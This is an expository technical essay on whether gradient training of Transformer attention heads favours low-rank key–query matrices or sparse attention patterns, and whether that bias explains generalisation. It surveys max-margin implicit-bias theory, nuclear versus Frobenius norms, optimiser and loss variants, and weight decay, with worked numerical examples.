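# Does attention training favour low-rank or sparse solutions, and does that explain generalisation?

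## What an attention layer learns, and the claim to be tested

A Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, uses attention to combine information from different places in a sequence. The sequence is made of tokens (words, pieces of words, or patches of an image), and each token enters the network as a list of numbers called an embedding. An attention layer contains several heads. For each token, a head computes how strongly to draw on each of the others, then adds up information from them in those proportions. Matrices of adjustable numbers, called parameters, govern both steps. Training sets the parameters by some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers the error on a set of examples.

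Many different matrices fit any finite set of examples equally well. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, points out that most solutions that fit an oversized network's training data do badly on new data. Gradient training nevertheless tends to find solutions that do well. In attention layers it often produces low-rank matrices, or heads that attend to very few tokens, and some researchers think this explains the good performance on new data. *Provable Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Nets* (2025), for instance, argues that the spectral structure of attention affects a Transformer's performance on new data more than its parameter count does, though its analysis leaves out optimisation.

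### One head and three tokens

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the embeddings of the tokens in a sequence, each with d numbers, and let z be the embedding of the token that is doing the attending, the query. A head has a key matrix K and a query matrix Q, each with d rows and m columns; m is the head dimension. Their product W = K Qᵀ is the key–query matrix, and it gives every token a score:

score of token t = xₜᵀ W z

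The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

aₜ = exp(score of t) / (sum of exp(score) over all tokens)

These numbers aₜ are the attention pattern. The head's output is the value–output matrix applied to the sum of all aₜ xₜ. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, also divides the scores by the square root of the head dimension, because large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish. W can absorb that constant. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the two halves of a head are separable, with W determining which tokens the head draws on and the value–output matrix determining what it copies from them.

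Take d = 2 and three tokens, x₁ = (1, 0), x₂ = (0, 1) and x₃ = (1, 1), with the third as the query. Let W have the rows (2, 0) and (0, −1). The scores for the three tokens are 2, −1 and 1, and the softmax turns them into weights of about 0.705, 0.035 and 0.26. If the value–output matrix is the identity, the output is (0.96, 0.29), which is mostly the first token with some of the third.

A second matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (−½, −½), also gives scores of exactly 2, −1 and 1, so training on this one sequence cannot distinguish it from W. If the third token, which is also the query, changes to (1, −1), W gives attention of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, while the second matrix gives one third to each token. Which matrix generalises depends on the right answer for the new sequence, which the training sequence does not determine.

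### Rank and two ways of measuring size

The two matrices differ in rank, which is the number of nonzero singular values. A 2×2 matrix maps the unit circle to an ellipse, and its singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's two axes. The first matrix has singular values 2 and 1, so its rank is two. The second flattens the circle into a line segment with a half-length of about 1.58, so its singular values are about 1.58 and 0, and its rank is one.

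The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. The first matrix has a Frobenius norm of 2.24 and a nuclear norm of 3, and the second has 1.58 for both. Matrices with the same Frobenius norm can have different nuclear norms. Singular values of 1 and 1 give the same Frobenius norm, 1.41, as singular values of 1.41 and 0, but the nuclear norm is 2 for the first pair and 1.41 for the second. Keeping the nuclear norm small therefore tends to concentrate a matrix in few directions, while keeping the Frobenius norm small does not by itself have this effect. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) connects the nuclear norm to training K and Q separately and the Frobenius norm to training W as a single matrix.

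The rank of W = K Qᵀ cannot exceed the head dimension m, however the model is trained. Elhage and colleagues put typical head dimensions at 64 or 128, while embeddings in large models can have tens of thousands of entries. In such a model, W has low rank relative to its size even before training.

### Three things that go by the same names

People use "low-rank" and "sparse" for at least three different objects, including the head's parameter matrix W and its attention pattern. The rank of W is the same for every input. The attention pattern depends on the input, and it is sparse when nearly all of its mass sits on one or a few tokens. Low rank and sparse attention don't imply each other. Multiplying the first example matrix by ten changes the scores to 20, −10 and 10, which puts more than 99.99% of the attention on the first token, but the rank is still two. The second matrix has rank one,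 but it spreads its attention evenly over the changed sequence.

Real networks show sparse attention patterns. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) finds that in trained vision Transformers each image patch attends mostly to itself in the early layers, while deeper layers move towards column-sparse patterns, in which most patches attend to the same few. This finding does not establish the rank of the underlying W.

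The target can be sparse as well: the correct answer may depend on only a few of the input tokens, whatever model one trains. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, use a task of this type, where the head must copy the token that stands a fixed number of places before the end. A head that learns to attend to one token there has learnt the task, and its sparsity is weak evidence for any general preference. Theorists can also build low rank into the target, as *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) does by defining the function to be learnt through a matrix of chosen rank. (There is a further literature on the rank of activations, the vectors that flow through the network. *The Gradient Does Not See Rank* (2026) cites a result that these lose rank extremely fast with depth in a network of pure attention. That concerns what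 the layers output and should not be read as a result about W.)

### Implicit bias, in the simplest case

Implicit bias is a training procedure's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, when no penalty term favours them. The standard example is logistic regression, which sorts points into two classes by the sign of w·x, where w is a vector of parameters. The loss for a point x falls towards zero as w·x moves further from zero on the correct side. When some w separates the classes perfectly, lengthening it always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. During training, w therefore grows without limit, and only its direction affects the classification.

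Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* which direction gradient descent picks. In their example, one class contains the points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), the other contains their mirror images, and there are a dozen less critical points. Any direction within a range of about 127 degrees separates those four points by class. The margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point, is 0.5 for the horizontal direction and 1.41 for the diagonal, the largest possible. Gradient descent converges to the diagonal direction from any starting point.

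The reason lies in the exponential tail of the loss. Far along in training, each point pulls on w with a strength proportional to exp(−w·x). Suppose w has reached (10, 0). The point (0.5, 1.5) then has w·x = 5 and the point (1.5, 0.5) has w·x = 15, so the former pulls about 22,000 times as hard, and it pulls w upwards. The imbalance fades only as w approaches the diagonal, where both points pull equally. In general only the points nearest the boundary, the support vectors, end up counting. Formally, after t steps

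w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows at most like log log t,

where ŵ is the shortest vector with w·x ≥ 1 for every point (after flipping the sign of the points in the second class). This is the maximum-margin solution, and nothing in the loss mentions length or margin. For attention, Tarzanagh and colleagues put tokens in the place of the data points, with the wanted token on one side and the rest on the other.

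Vardi explains that standard bounds guarantee good performance on new data for linear classifiers with a large margin, so the bias explains generalisation in that case. It is less clear how far this explanation extends. Convergence is very slow, because the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. The result also depends on the optimiser. When Soudry and colleagues rescaled one coordinate of their data and trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, the classifier separated the classes perfectly but did not converge to the maximum-margin direction. Language models are rarely trained with plain gradient descent. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, for example, Chai and Xiong (2026) train their Transformers with Muon, a newer optimiser, for the hidden matrices and with Adam for everything else.

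### Training error, test error and what counts as unseen

Training error is measured on the sequences a model learnt from, and test error on sequences it has not seen. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. "Error" can mean the share of wrong answers or the average loss, and one can fall while the other rises. When Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier from epoch 50 to epoch 4,000, its share of wrong answers on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18.

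Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, object that the gap between training and test error explains little in modern networks, because once training error reaches zero, the gap is the test error. They suggest instead comparing a network that reuses a finite training set with an identical one that gets fresh samples at every step. On synthetic images, they trained the first on 50,000 examples for 100 passes and the second on 5 million examples once. Test performance was close at the end of training, and for 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures the two were often within 3 percentage points. If this holds broadly, an alternative to the implicit-bias explanation is that some architectures do well on finite data because they learn quickly from unlimited data and reusing examples does little harm to their test performance. The evidence comes from image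 classification, almost all of it with convolutional networks, so this explanation is possible but not established for Transformers on text.

"Unseen" also covers different situations. The mildest is a new sequence from the same distribution, the case nearly all learning theory assumes. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) provides an unusually clean example at scale. Its model trained on the first 210 billion tokens of a shuffled corpus, leaving 3.6 trillion unseen tokens from the same distribution.

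In the copying task of Singh and colleagues, the training sequences had 8 to 16 tokens, and two heads with different position encodings both fitted those lengths. The head with rotary position encoding, where scores depend on the distance between two tokens, still got 83% right at length 48. The head with a learned vector for each absolute position was perfect up to length 16 but fell to about 7% beyond it, with chance at 5%. The second head failed because the vectors for later positions never received any gradient, and a preference among solutions cannot correct parameters that training never updates.

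Another case is shifted sequences, which contain a new type of content. *To See the Unseen* (2026) tests Transformers on logic problems written with symbols absent from training and finds that an inductive bias of training makes generalisation worse, because the embeddings of the unused tokens collapse together.

Many large language models train on most of their data about once, which complicates the idea of a finite training set. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a run that completes 0.89 passes over each source, so no document is repeated, although near-duplicates remain across sources. Each batch in such a run is new to the model, so the loss on it is close to a test loss. The model also never reaches zero training error, so the question of which zero-error solution training selects hardly arises. A preference for low rank could still affect sample complexity, the number of examples needed to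 reach a given test error.

Pretraining is starting to repeat data again, though, because text is running short. Chai and Xiong find that a second pass is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much per token as fresh data, and that the average repeated token drops to half the value of a fresh one after roughly four to ten passes, depending on the number of tokens per parameter. With a fixed stock of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Large models also memorise sooner. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that two 70-billion-parameter models could reproduce 47% and 67% of a set of documents after six passes, against under 1% for models of up to 13 billion. So the proposal applies most directly to small datasets, fine-tuning and heavily repeated pretraining. It applies to a single pass only in its weaker, sample-complexity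 form.

### The claim as a chain

Anyone who holds that a low-rank or sparse bias explains generalisation in Transformers needs all of the following to be true.

1. Among the solutions that fit the data, gradient training of attention favours those with a low-rank W or sparse attention patterns. This is a mathematical question, and the answer can change with the optimiser, the loss and the architecture. Vardi cites a proof that gradient flow on small two-layer networks with the common ReLU activation, trained with squared error, has no bias towards low rank.

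2. The preference shows in the weights of models that people actually train. A theorem about infinite training time may describe nothing that a real run gets near, given convergence as slow as 1/log t.

3. The structure comes from training itself. A small head dimension would produce low rank with any training method, and a one-token target would produce sparse attention. Weight decay, the routine shrinking of all weights at each step, is a further suspect. It is part of training, but somebody chose to add it, and earlier measurements cited in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) found that it strengthens the tendency to low rank across many architectures.

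4. The structure is enough to give low test error from finite data. Low rank alone does not guarantee this, because a matrix can have low rank and be the wrong matrix. If the first example matrix above is the true rule, then the rank-one alternative fits the training sequence perfectly and fails on the next one. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* notes that the earlier theory linking weight decay to a small nuclear norm of W gave no explicit relation between that bias and generalisation.

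5. Test error changes when someone changes the structure and holds the rest fixed. A correlation will not do. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* studies grokking, where a model's test accuracy jumps long after it has fitted the training data, and concedes that seeing rank collapse before the jump does not establish a cause. There is some evidence pointing the other way. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) compares gradient descent with sharpness-aware minimisation, a variant that steers towards flat regions of the loss. In Transformers the variant had a weaker bias towards simple solutions and generalised better. Simplicity in that paper means learning a few dominant directions in the data first, which is related to low rank in W without being the same thing.

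## Predicting which weights gradient descent will favour

Theorists have studied the bias of gradient training itself in most detail for a single attention head that sorts sequences into two classes. Tarzanagh and colleagues use n training sequences of T tokens each. Sequence i has a query zᵢ and a label Yᵢ, which is +1 or −1. A readout vector v reduces the head's weighted average of the tokens to one number, whose sign is the predicted label. The loss falls as Yᵢ times this number rises. Training changes W but not v, partly because a flexible readout could fit the labels by itself, and we would then learn nothing about attention.

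### Why the key–query matrix grows without limit

Each token has a payoff, γ = Y vᵀx, which is the signed output the model would give if the head attended only to that token. (The papers call γ the token score, but unlike the attention score xᵀWz, it does not depend on W.) The token with the highest payoff in a sequence is the optimal token. The head outputs an average of its tokens weighted by attention, so the signed output is the same weighted average of their payoffs, Σ aₜγₜ, and cannot exceed the highest payoff. The loss is therefore lowest when all the attention is on the optimal token.

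No finite W can put all the attention on the optimal token, because softmax gives every token a positive share. In a sequence of two tokens whose scores differ by g, the higher-scoring token gets 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) of the attention, which is 0.88 for g = 2, 0.993 for g = 5 and 0.99995 for g = 10. If some W gives the optimal token the highest score in every sequence, scaling up that W brings the loss arbitrarily close to its lower limit. Training that drives the loss to this limit must push the norm of W to infinity.

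The direction of W still has to be predicted. Write W as R times a matrix U of norm 1. A competitor whose score under U trails the optimal token's by some gap gets about exp(−R × gap) times as much attention as the optimal token. Suppose there are two competitors, and one choice of U gives gaps of 0.5 and 0.9 while another gives 0.7 and 0.7. At R = 2, the competitors' combined attention relative to the optimal token is similar for the two choices, at 0.53 and 0.49. At R = 20, it is about 27 times as large for the first choice as for the second. As R grows, the competitor with the smallest gap dominates the total, so the best direction is the one that makes the smallest gap, called the margin, as large as possible.

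In attention, the exponential in the logistic regression argument comes from the softmax. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues first made this argument in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023), for a simpler head with one trained query vector. They stress that the argument does not need a loss with an exponential tail. Even the linear loss ℓ(u) = −u gives the same direction.

### Two norms, two predictions

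The max-margin direction solves a constrained problem:

minimise the norm of W, subject to (x_opt − xₜ)ᵀ W z ≥ 1 for every other token t in every sequence.

The norm is the Frobenius norm if training adjusts the entries of W directly. If it adjusts K and Q separately, the quantity to minimise is ½(‖K‖² + ‖Q‖²), with Frobenius norms, which is also what weight decay on K and Q penalises. For a given W, this quantity is smallest when K and Q each take the square root of every singular value s. Each singular value then contributes ½(s + s) = s, so the total is the nuclear norm of W. The head dimension m limits the rank of W, but this limit doesn't change the solution if the solution without it already has rank m or less.

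Tarzanagh and colleagues prove both statements for the regularisation path, which consists of the parameters with the lowest training loss within each norm bound R, as R grows. Increasing R is used as a proxy for training longer, and in logistic regression the path and gradient descent end in the same direction. But the path takes the best solution at every R, and gradient descent on attention can miss it. In simulations, gradient descent on W lined up with the Frobenius-norm solution, and gradient descent on K and Q lined up with the nuclear-norm solution. The paper left a proof for gradient descent on K and Q as an open problem.

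The theorem needs one optimal token per sequence and a W that satisfies the constraints. Such a W exists for almost all datasets when d ≥ max(T − 1, n), where "almost all" means that a little random noise in the embeddings is enough. This condition on d is far from necessary. It is sufficient because, if the n queries are linearly independent (which needs d ≥ n), the vector Wzᵢ can be chosen freely for each sequence. Wzᵢ must then satisfy T − 1 inequalities, which is possible if the T − 1 differences between the optimal token and the others are also linearly independent (which needs d ≥ T − 1).

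Tarzanagh and colleagues also show that every solution has rank at most n. Any part of W that acts on directions outside the span of the queries adds to the norm without changing any score, so the minimum has no such part. The bound holds for the Frobenius solution as well as the nuclear one, so it doesn't support the nuclear norm in particular. If a head's query is the same in every sequence, gradient descent on W from zero gives a matrix of rank one, regardless of the rest of the data. A language model, however, trains on far more queries than its embeddings have entries, so the bound doesn't restrict the rank. Low rank in such a model would have to come from minimising the nuclear norm, which tends to produce low rank but doesn't guarantee it.

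### An unseen pair in a 2×2 matrix

The two predictions differ in a small example. Let the tokens and the queries both be the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each sequence contains one of these tokens and a filler token (0, 0), whose score is always 0. The score of token i under query j is the entry Wᵢⱼ. The readout v = (1, 1) maps the real token to 1 and the filler to 0, so with positive labels the head should select the real token. Training includes every pair except token 2 with query 2, which gives the constraints W₁₁ ≥ 1, W₁₂ ≥ 1 and W₂₁ ≥ 1.

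Every nonzero entry increases the Frobenius norm, so the solution that minimises it sets W₂₂ to 0. The nuclear norm is the sum of the two singular values, and its square equals the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. With the three constrained entries at 1 and W₂₂ = x, this equals 4 + (1 − x)² for x between 0 and 1 and (1 + x)² for x above 1, so it is smallest at x = 1.

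| | Frobenius solution | Nuclear solution |
|---|---|---|
| W, row by row | (1, 1), (1, 0) | (1, 1), (1, 1) |
| Singular values | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2 and 0 |
| Rank | 2 | 1 |
| Frobenius norm | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2 |
| Nuclear norm | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 2 |
| Attention to token 2 under query 2, with W multiplied by 5 | 0.5 | 0.993 |

Both matrices fit the training pairs with the same margin. On the unseen pair, the Frobenius head splits its attention evenly between the token and the filler however large W becomes, while the nuclear head selects the token.

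The difference comes from the gradients. When training adjusts W directly, W₂₂ never moves, because no training score involves it. With separate matrices K and Q, W₂₂ is the inner product of their second rows. Training on token 2 with query 1 moves the second row of K towards the first row of Q, and training on token 1 with query 2 moves the second row of Q towards the first row of K. The inner product of those first rows is W₁₁, which is positive, so W₂₂ rises as well.

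Whether this helps generalisation depends on the true rule. If both tokens matter under both queries, the true W has rank one, and the nuclear head generalises correctly from three pairs to the fourth. If instead query 2 should ignore token 2 and prefer the filler, the true W has −1 for that pair and rank two. The nuclear head then puts 99.3% of its attention on the wrong token, while the Frobenius head does less badly because it scores token 2 and the filler equally.

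The example also shows how loose the general conditions are. With d = 2 and n = 3, it doesn't meet the sufficient condition for a solution to exist, yet solutions exist. The rank bound of n allows rank two, but the solution with the smallest nuclear norm has rank one.

### From the ideal path to gradient descent

Gradient descent does not always follow the regularisation path, even when it trains W directly. Suppose that the scores depend on the first two coordinates of a token's embedding and the payoffs on a third. One sequence has four tokens, whose first two coordinates are (−1, −1) for A, (1, 1) for B, (1, −1) for C and (−1, 1) for D. The payoffs are 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C and D, so A is optimal. But if W already favours B strongly, with scores of 6 for B, 0 for C and D, and −6 for A, then A gets about 1/400 as much attention as C or D. Almost all of the gradient comes from C and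 D, and it pushes the head further towards B.

Tarzanagh and colleagues call a choice like B locally optimal when the chosen token has a higher payoff than every competitor that lies exactly on the margin in the max-margin solution for the chosen tokens. Gradient descent that starts near that solution's direction with a large enough norm converges to that direction. In the example, C and D lie on the margin but A does not, so A's higher payoff doesn't stop B from being locally optimal. The head ends up selecting the wrong token, with a sparse attention pattern and a large margin.

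Gradient descent is less likely to settle on a worse token as the dimension d grows. When d is large, nearly every competing token tends to lie on the margin, so the best token is among the neighbours of any worse one and can draw gradient descent away from it. In random problems with five sequences of five tokens, 500 for each value of d, the share of runs that reached the global solution approached 100% as d grew. It is still a conjecture that this always happens in large dimensions. When the globally optimal tokens were hard to separate, gradient descent tended towards other tokens with a larger margin, so the preference for a wide margin can work against selecting the right token. For the simpler single-query model, the guarantee that every starting point leads to the global direction holds only for a single training sequence whose non-optimal tokens all have the same payoff.

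Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, extend the global guarantee to many sequences and add rates. They train W directly with normalised gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its length so that every step has the same size. From any starting direction, provided the initial matrix is small, W approaches the Frobenius solution, and the distance between the two directions shrinks at least as fast as t^(−3/4). The norm of W grows in proportion to t, and the attention to the optimal token is at least

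1 / (1 + (T − 1) e^(−ct))

for some constant c that depends on the data and the step size. The attention pattern therefore becomes sparse exponentially fast, while the direction of W improves only polynomially. A head can attend to a single token long before its matrix resembles the max-margin solution, and one cannot infer the second from the first.

This result requires two assumptions about the data. All non-optimal tokens in a sequence must have the same payoff, and the tokens must be nearly orthogonal. In the paper's example, the tokens are nearly orthogonal when the dimension d is at least of the order n²T², for n sequences of T tokens. For 100 sequences of ten tokens, that is about a million dimensions, up to constants and logarithms. Plain gradient descent also converges globally under the same conditions.

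All of this concerns W as a single matrix, and so the Frobenius norm. Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, took up the case that matters for low rank, gradient flow on separate K and Q. Their first theorem restricts both matrices to be diagonal, which makes the mechanism easy to see. Each diagonal entry of W is then a product β = kq of one number from K and one from Q. If g is the pull of the loss on β, then k changes at the rate gq and q at the rate gk. The sum k + q therefore grows by the factor e^G, where G is the pull accumulated so far, and the difference k − q shrinks by the same factor. Starting from β = 0, this gives

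β = c · sinh(2G),

with c fixed by the initial size of k and q. Direct training from zero would simply give β = G. Suppose two entries have accumulated pulls of 5 and 4. Direct training leaves them in the ratio 1.25, and the product form in the ratio 7.4 if both started with the same c. With pulls of 50 and 40, the ratios are 1.25 and nearly 500 million. Entries that lag behind become negligible, and a diagonal matrix with few non-negligible entries is close to low rank.

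Sheen and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that the limit is a diagonal matrix of least nuclear norm that satisfies the margin constraints. They assume that all non-optimal tokens in a sequence have the same payoff, although they say that small deviations would be harmless. The head dimension must be at least d, which excludes the narrow heads of real Transformers. The initial loss must be lower than it would be with one sequence completely wrong and all the others perfect. For n sequences of two tokens with payoffs a and −a, and a head that starts at W = 0, this means n ≤ e^a + 1, so with a thousand sequences a must be at least about 7. Finally, they assume rather than prove that W divided by its margin converges.

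Their second theorem drops the diagonal restriction but requires conditions on the data. The optimal tokens of different sequences must be orthogonal, as must the queries. Each query must be parallel to its own optimal token, and the non-optimal tokens must come in pairs whose sum points along the optimal one. K and Q must also start aligned with these directions, and gradient flow then preserves the alignment. Under these conditions, the limit solves the full nuclear-norm problem.

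The theorem is weaker evidence for a low-rank bias than it sounds. Because of the orthogonality, each sequence has a direction that no other sequence's constraints involve, so the solution needs one nonzero singular value per sequence and has rank n, the most that the general bound allows. The Frobenius problem on the same data has the same solution, which can be checked by averaging the constraints over each pair of non-optimal tokens. The theorem therefore covers full matrices only on data where the choice of norm does not affect where training ends. The 2×2 example, where the choice does matter, falls outside the theorem because two of its sequences share an optimal token. For such data, the nuclear-norm prediction rests on the regularisation path and on simulations. It also has no convergence rate, because the rates of Vasudeva and colleagues apply to a merged W.

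### Selecting several tokens

The head ends up attending to a single token because the readout is linear. The output for a mixture of tokens is then a weighted average of the outputs for each token, which is never better than the output for the best token. In a Transformer, a small neural network usually follows the attention layer, and with a nonlinear readout a mixture can do better than any one token.

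Tarzanagh and colleagues solve a case in which the tokens are orthogonal with length 1, and the objective is a linear readout minus λ times the squared length of the head's output. The penalty is λ for a single token and λ/2 for an even mixture of two, because averaging orthogonal vectors shortens them. When λ exceeds the difference between the readout's scores for the best two tokens, the optimal attention pattern contains at least two tokens, and a further condition on the scores of the lower-ranked tokens limits how many. In simulations with ten tokens, the head selected one token at λ = 0 and all ten once λ passed about 2.

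For this situation they propose that W splits into a finite matrix plus a growing multiple of a fixed direction. The direction determines which tokens drop out. It is the matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm that gives all selected tokens in a sequence equal scores and every other token a score at least 1 lower. The finite part sets the proportions among the selected tokens. In tests with a ReLU network as the readout, the average correlation between this formula and the matrix that gradient descent found was above 0.99 in the larger dimensions, while the single-token solution matched poorly. There is no proof that gradient descent must behave this way, and the experiments excluded runs in which some token's attention fell between one in a million and one in a thousand. The result still changes the prediction about sparsity, because a nonlinear readout can leave attention spread over several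 tokens, and predicting how many requires knowing the readout.

### Changing the optimiser, the loss or what else trains

The norm in the prediction also changes with the optimiser. Julistiono, Tarzanagh and Azizan (2024), in *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent*, study a family of methods that apply the gradient to a transformed copy of W and then transform back. The transformation raises the size of each entry to the power p − 1, and p = 2 is ordinary gradient descent. For p > 1, W converges in direction to the max-margin solution with the smallest entrywise p-norm, the p-th root of the sum of all |Wᵢⱼ|^p. As with gradient descent, this holds for locally optimal tokens and a starting point near the solution. Values of p close to 1 favour matrices with few large entries, which is sparsity in the entries of W and implies neither low rank nor a sparse attention pattern. In the 2×2 example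 every such norm gives W₂₂ = 0, since a nonzero entry there only adds cost. Mirror descent on a merged W would leave the unseen pair undecided for any p. (Adam and Muon, the optimisers in common use, have margins of their own.)

Julistiono and colleagues trained Transformers of three sizes to classify film reviews, with p = 1.1, 2 and 3. The p = 1.1 version had the best test accuracy at every size, by 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points over p = 2. But p = 3 also beat p = 2 at two of the three sizes, so accuracy did not consistently rise with sparser entries. The theory also gives little support at p = 1.1, because its bound on the distance to the max-margin solution shrinks very slowly. For p below 2, the bound shrinks like 1/(log k)^(p−1) after k steps, and at p = 1.1 this factor is still about 0.77 after a million steps.

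Squared loss changes the argument more, because it does not keep falling as the output grows. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) study a task where the head must find the earlier token that matches the query and output the token that came after it. They simplify the model to one trainable matrix, a merged W. A finite W could reach zero loss only by mixing several tokens into exactly the right answer. For random Gaussian tokens in enough dimensions, they prove that with high probability no such mixture exists, so W must go to infinity in any run whose loss goes to zero.

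By their theorem, such a run converges in direction to the Frobenius max-margin solution, and after τ steps the norm has grown to roughly ½ log τ times the norm of that solution. The attention left on the closest competitor thus falls roughly like 1/√τ, to about a thousandth after a million steps. Besides success, the theorem assumes that the terms peculiar to squared loss settle down or become negligible late in training, which is close to assuming that the problem turns into the familiar one. Gonon and colleagues checked this on one representative run. In other configurations the cosine similarity with the max-margin direction stopped between 0.8 and 0.95, and they could not tell whether those runs were slow or converging to a different direction. They leave the case of separate K and Q open, so the nuclear-norm prediction has no proof for squared loss.

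Training the readout together with W removes the main reason for W to grow. Once some readout can separate the head's outputs for the two classes, increasing the readout's norm is enough to take the loss to zero. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2025) proves that something like this happens on a simple task, deciding whether a string of a's and b's begins and ends with the same letter. In the first phase, W and the readout both grow quickly, and the head learns to give more than an equal share of attention to the first token when the letters match and to the second token when they differ. In the second phase, W changes by a bounded amount, while the readout keeps growing logarithmically and turns towards its own max-margin direction. On this account, the margin argument describes the readout rather than W, which is determined in the early phase.

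The result depends partly on the set-up. Huang and colleagues divide the attention scores by a large constant, which makes W nearly stop growing, and their theorem covers a limited stretch of training whose length depends on that constant. When Vasudeva and colleagues train jointly with Gaussian tokens and other step sizes, W keeps growing and approaches the Frobenius solution, but the distance shrinks only like 1/log t, compared with t^(−3/4) for a fixed readout. Ignoring constants, these are 0.11 and 0.001 after ten thousand steps. For the simpler model with one trained query, Tarzanagh and colleagues find that joint training on the regularisation path can also loosen the margin constraints, so that the head needs the full margin only in sequences closest to the readout's boundary. Which of these cases resembles a real Transformer depends on relative learning rates and scaling, and the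 prediction for W is much less certain than with a fixed readout.

The embeddings have been fixed so far, but in a real model they train too. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025, *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*) study a classifier with a fixed readout v, where a special token added to every sequence supplies the query. They show that one gradient step moves each word's embedding along v by an amount proportional to its signed frequency, which is how much more often the word occurs in positive than in negative sequences. They then freeze the word embeddings and train only the special token's embedding, which grows without bound. If its direction converges, the limit selects every word that determines the label and is the max-margin direction for the words it selects. It may also select some, but not all, of the irrelevant words.

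For this second part, Wu and colleagues assume that each sequence contains exactly one word that reveals the label, with the other words equally common in both classes. The theorem requires an enormous first gradient step and an embedding dimension greater than roughly the sixteenth power of that step size. For ten sequences of ten tokens, this comes to more than 10⁸⁹ dimensions, so the theorem describes a mechanism rather than a model that anyone could build. The mechanism does appear in practice. In a two-layer model with all parameters trained on film and restaurant reviews, words more strongly associated with one class had embeddings that overlapped more with the readout and received higher attention scores. This agrees with the frequency account but does not test whether the trained direction has the largest margin.

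## Accounting for weight decay and small initial weights

The margin predictions assume that nothing penalises large weights and that W grows very large. Training runs usually include weight decay and start from random weights, and either can lower the rank of W by itself. Researchers who find a low-rank W in a trained model therefore can't attribute the low rank to the margin until they have ruled out both as causes.

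### Why decay on K and Q acts on the rank of W

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step. Under plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding a penalty of (λ/2)(‖K‖² + ‖Q‖²) to the loss, where the norms are Frobenius norms and λ sets the strength. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) gives λ = 0.1 as the usual value for language models.

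A penalty of this kind on a single matrix shrinks its entries without lowering its rank. When the penalty is instead on the factors K and Q of a product W, its smallest value for a given W is the nuclear norm of W, as in the margin argument. This smallest penalty grows in proportion to the singular values of W, not their squares. For example, if the factors are single numbers with kq = 4, the penalty is 4 when k = q = 2 and about 32 when k = 8 and q = 0.5.

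To see that no pair can cost less, write W = U S Vᵀ, where S holds the singular values and U and V have orthonormal columns. Then

nuclear norm of W = trace of (UᵀK)(VᵀQ)ᵀ ≤ ‖K‖ ‖Q‖ ≤ ½(‖K‖² + ‖Q‖²).

The trace is the inner product of UᵀK and VᵀQ, so it cannot exceed the product of their lengths, and multiplying by Uᵀ or Vᵀ never makes a matrix longer. The last step holds because (‖K‖ − ‖Q‖)² is never negative. Both inequalities become equalities when KᵀK = QᵀQ, which means every pair of columns in K has the same inner product as the corresponding pair in Q. I will call such factors balanced. For single numbers, balance means k² = q².

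Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, show that training with the penalty leads to balanced factors. Let G be the direction in which the loss pushes W, that is, minus its gradient. When training has come to rest, the push from the loss cancels the decay:

GQ = λK and GᵀK = λQ.

Multiplying the first equation by Kᵀ on the left gives KᵀGQ = λKᵀK. Transposing the second and multiplying by Q on the right gives KᵀGQ = λQᵀQ. The left sides are the same, so KᵀK = QᵀQ. This holds for any differentiable loss that depends on K and Q only through their product.

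Their main theorem follows from this. K and Q are a local minimum of the penalised loss exactly when they are balanced and W = KQᵀ is a local minimum of

loss(W) + λ × (nuclear norm of W)

among matrices of rank at most m. Anyone who trains a head with this penalty is therefore solving a problem with a nuclear-norm penalty, usually without intending to. The theorem leaves open which local minimum training reaches, and Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the two versions of the problem can lead to different ones.

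Language models rarely train until they come to rest, so the speed matters as well. Under gradient flow, the loss contributes the same terms to the rate of change of KᵀK and of QᵀQ. These terms cancel in the difference and leave only the decay:

KᵀK − QᵀQ at time t = (its initial value) × e^(−2λt),

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. As the imbalance disappears, the gap between the two penalties also closes exponentially fast, provided K and Q stay bounded. They do under gradient flow if the loss has a lower limit, as most losses do. At a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the imbalance shrinks by a factor of e every 5,000 steps, which is early in a long run.

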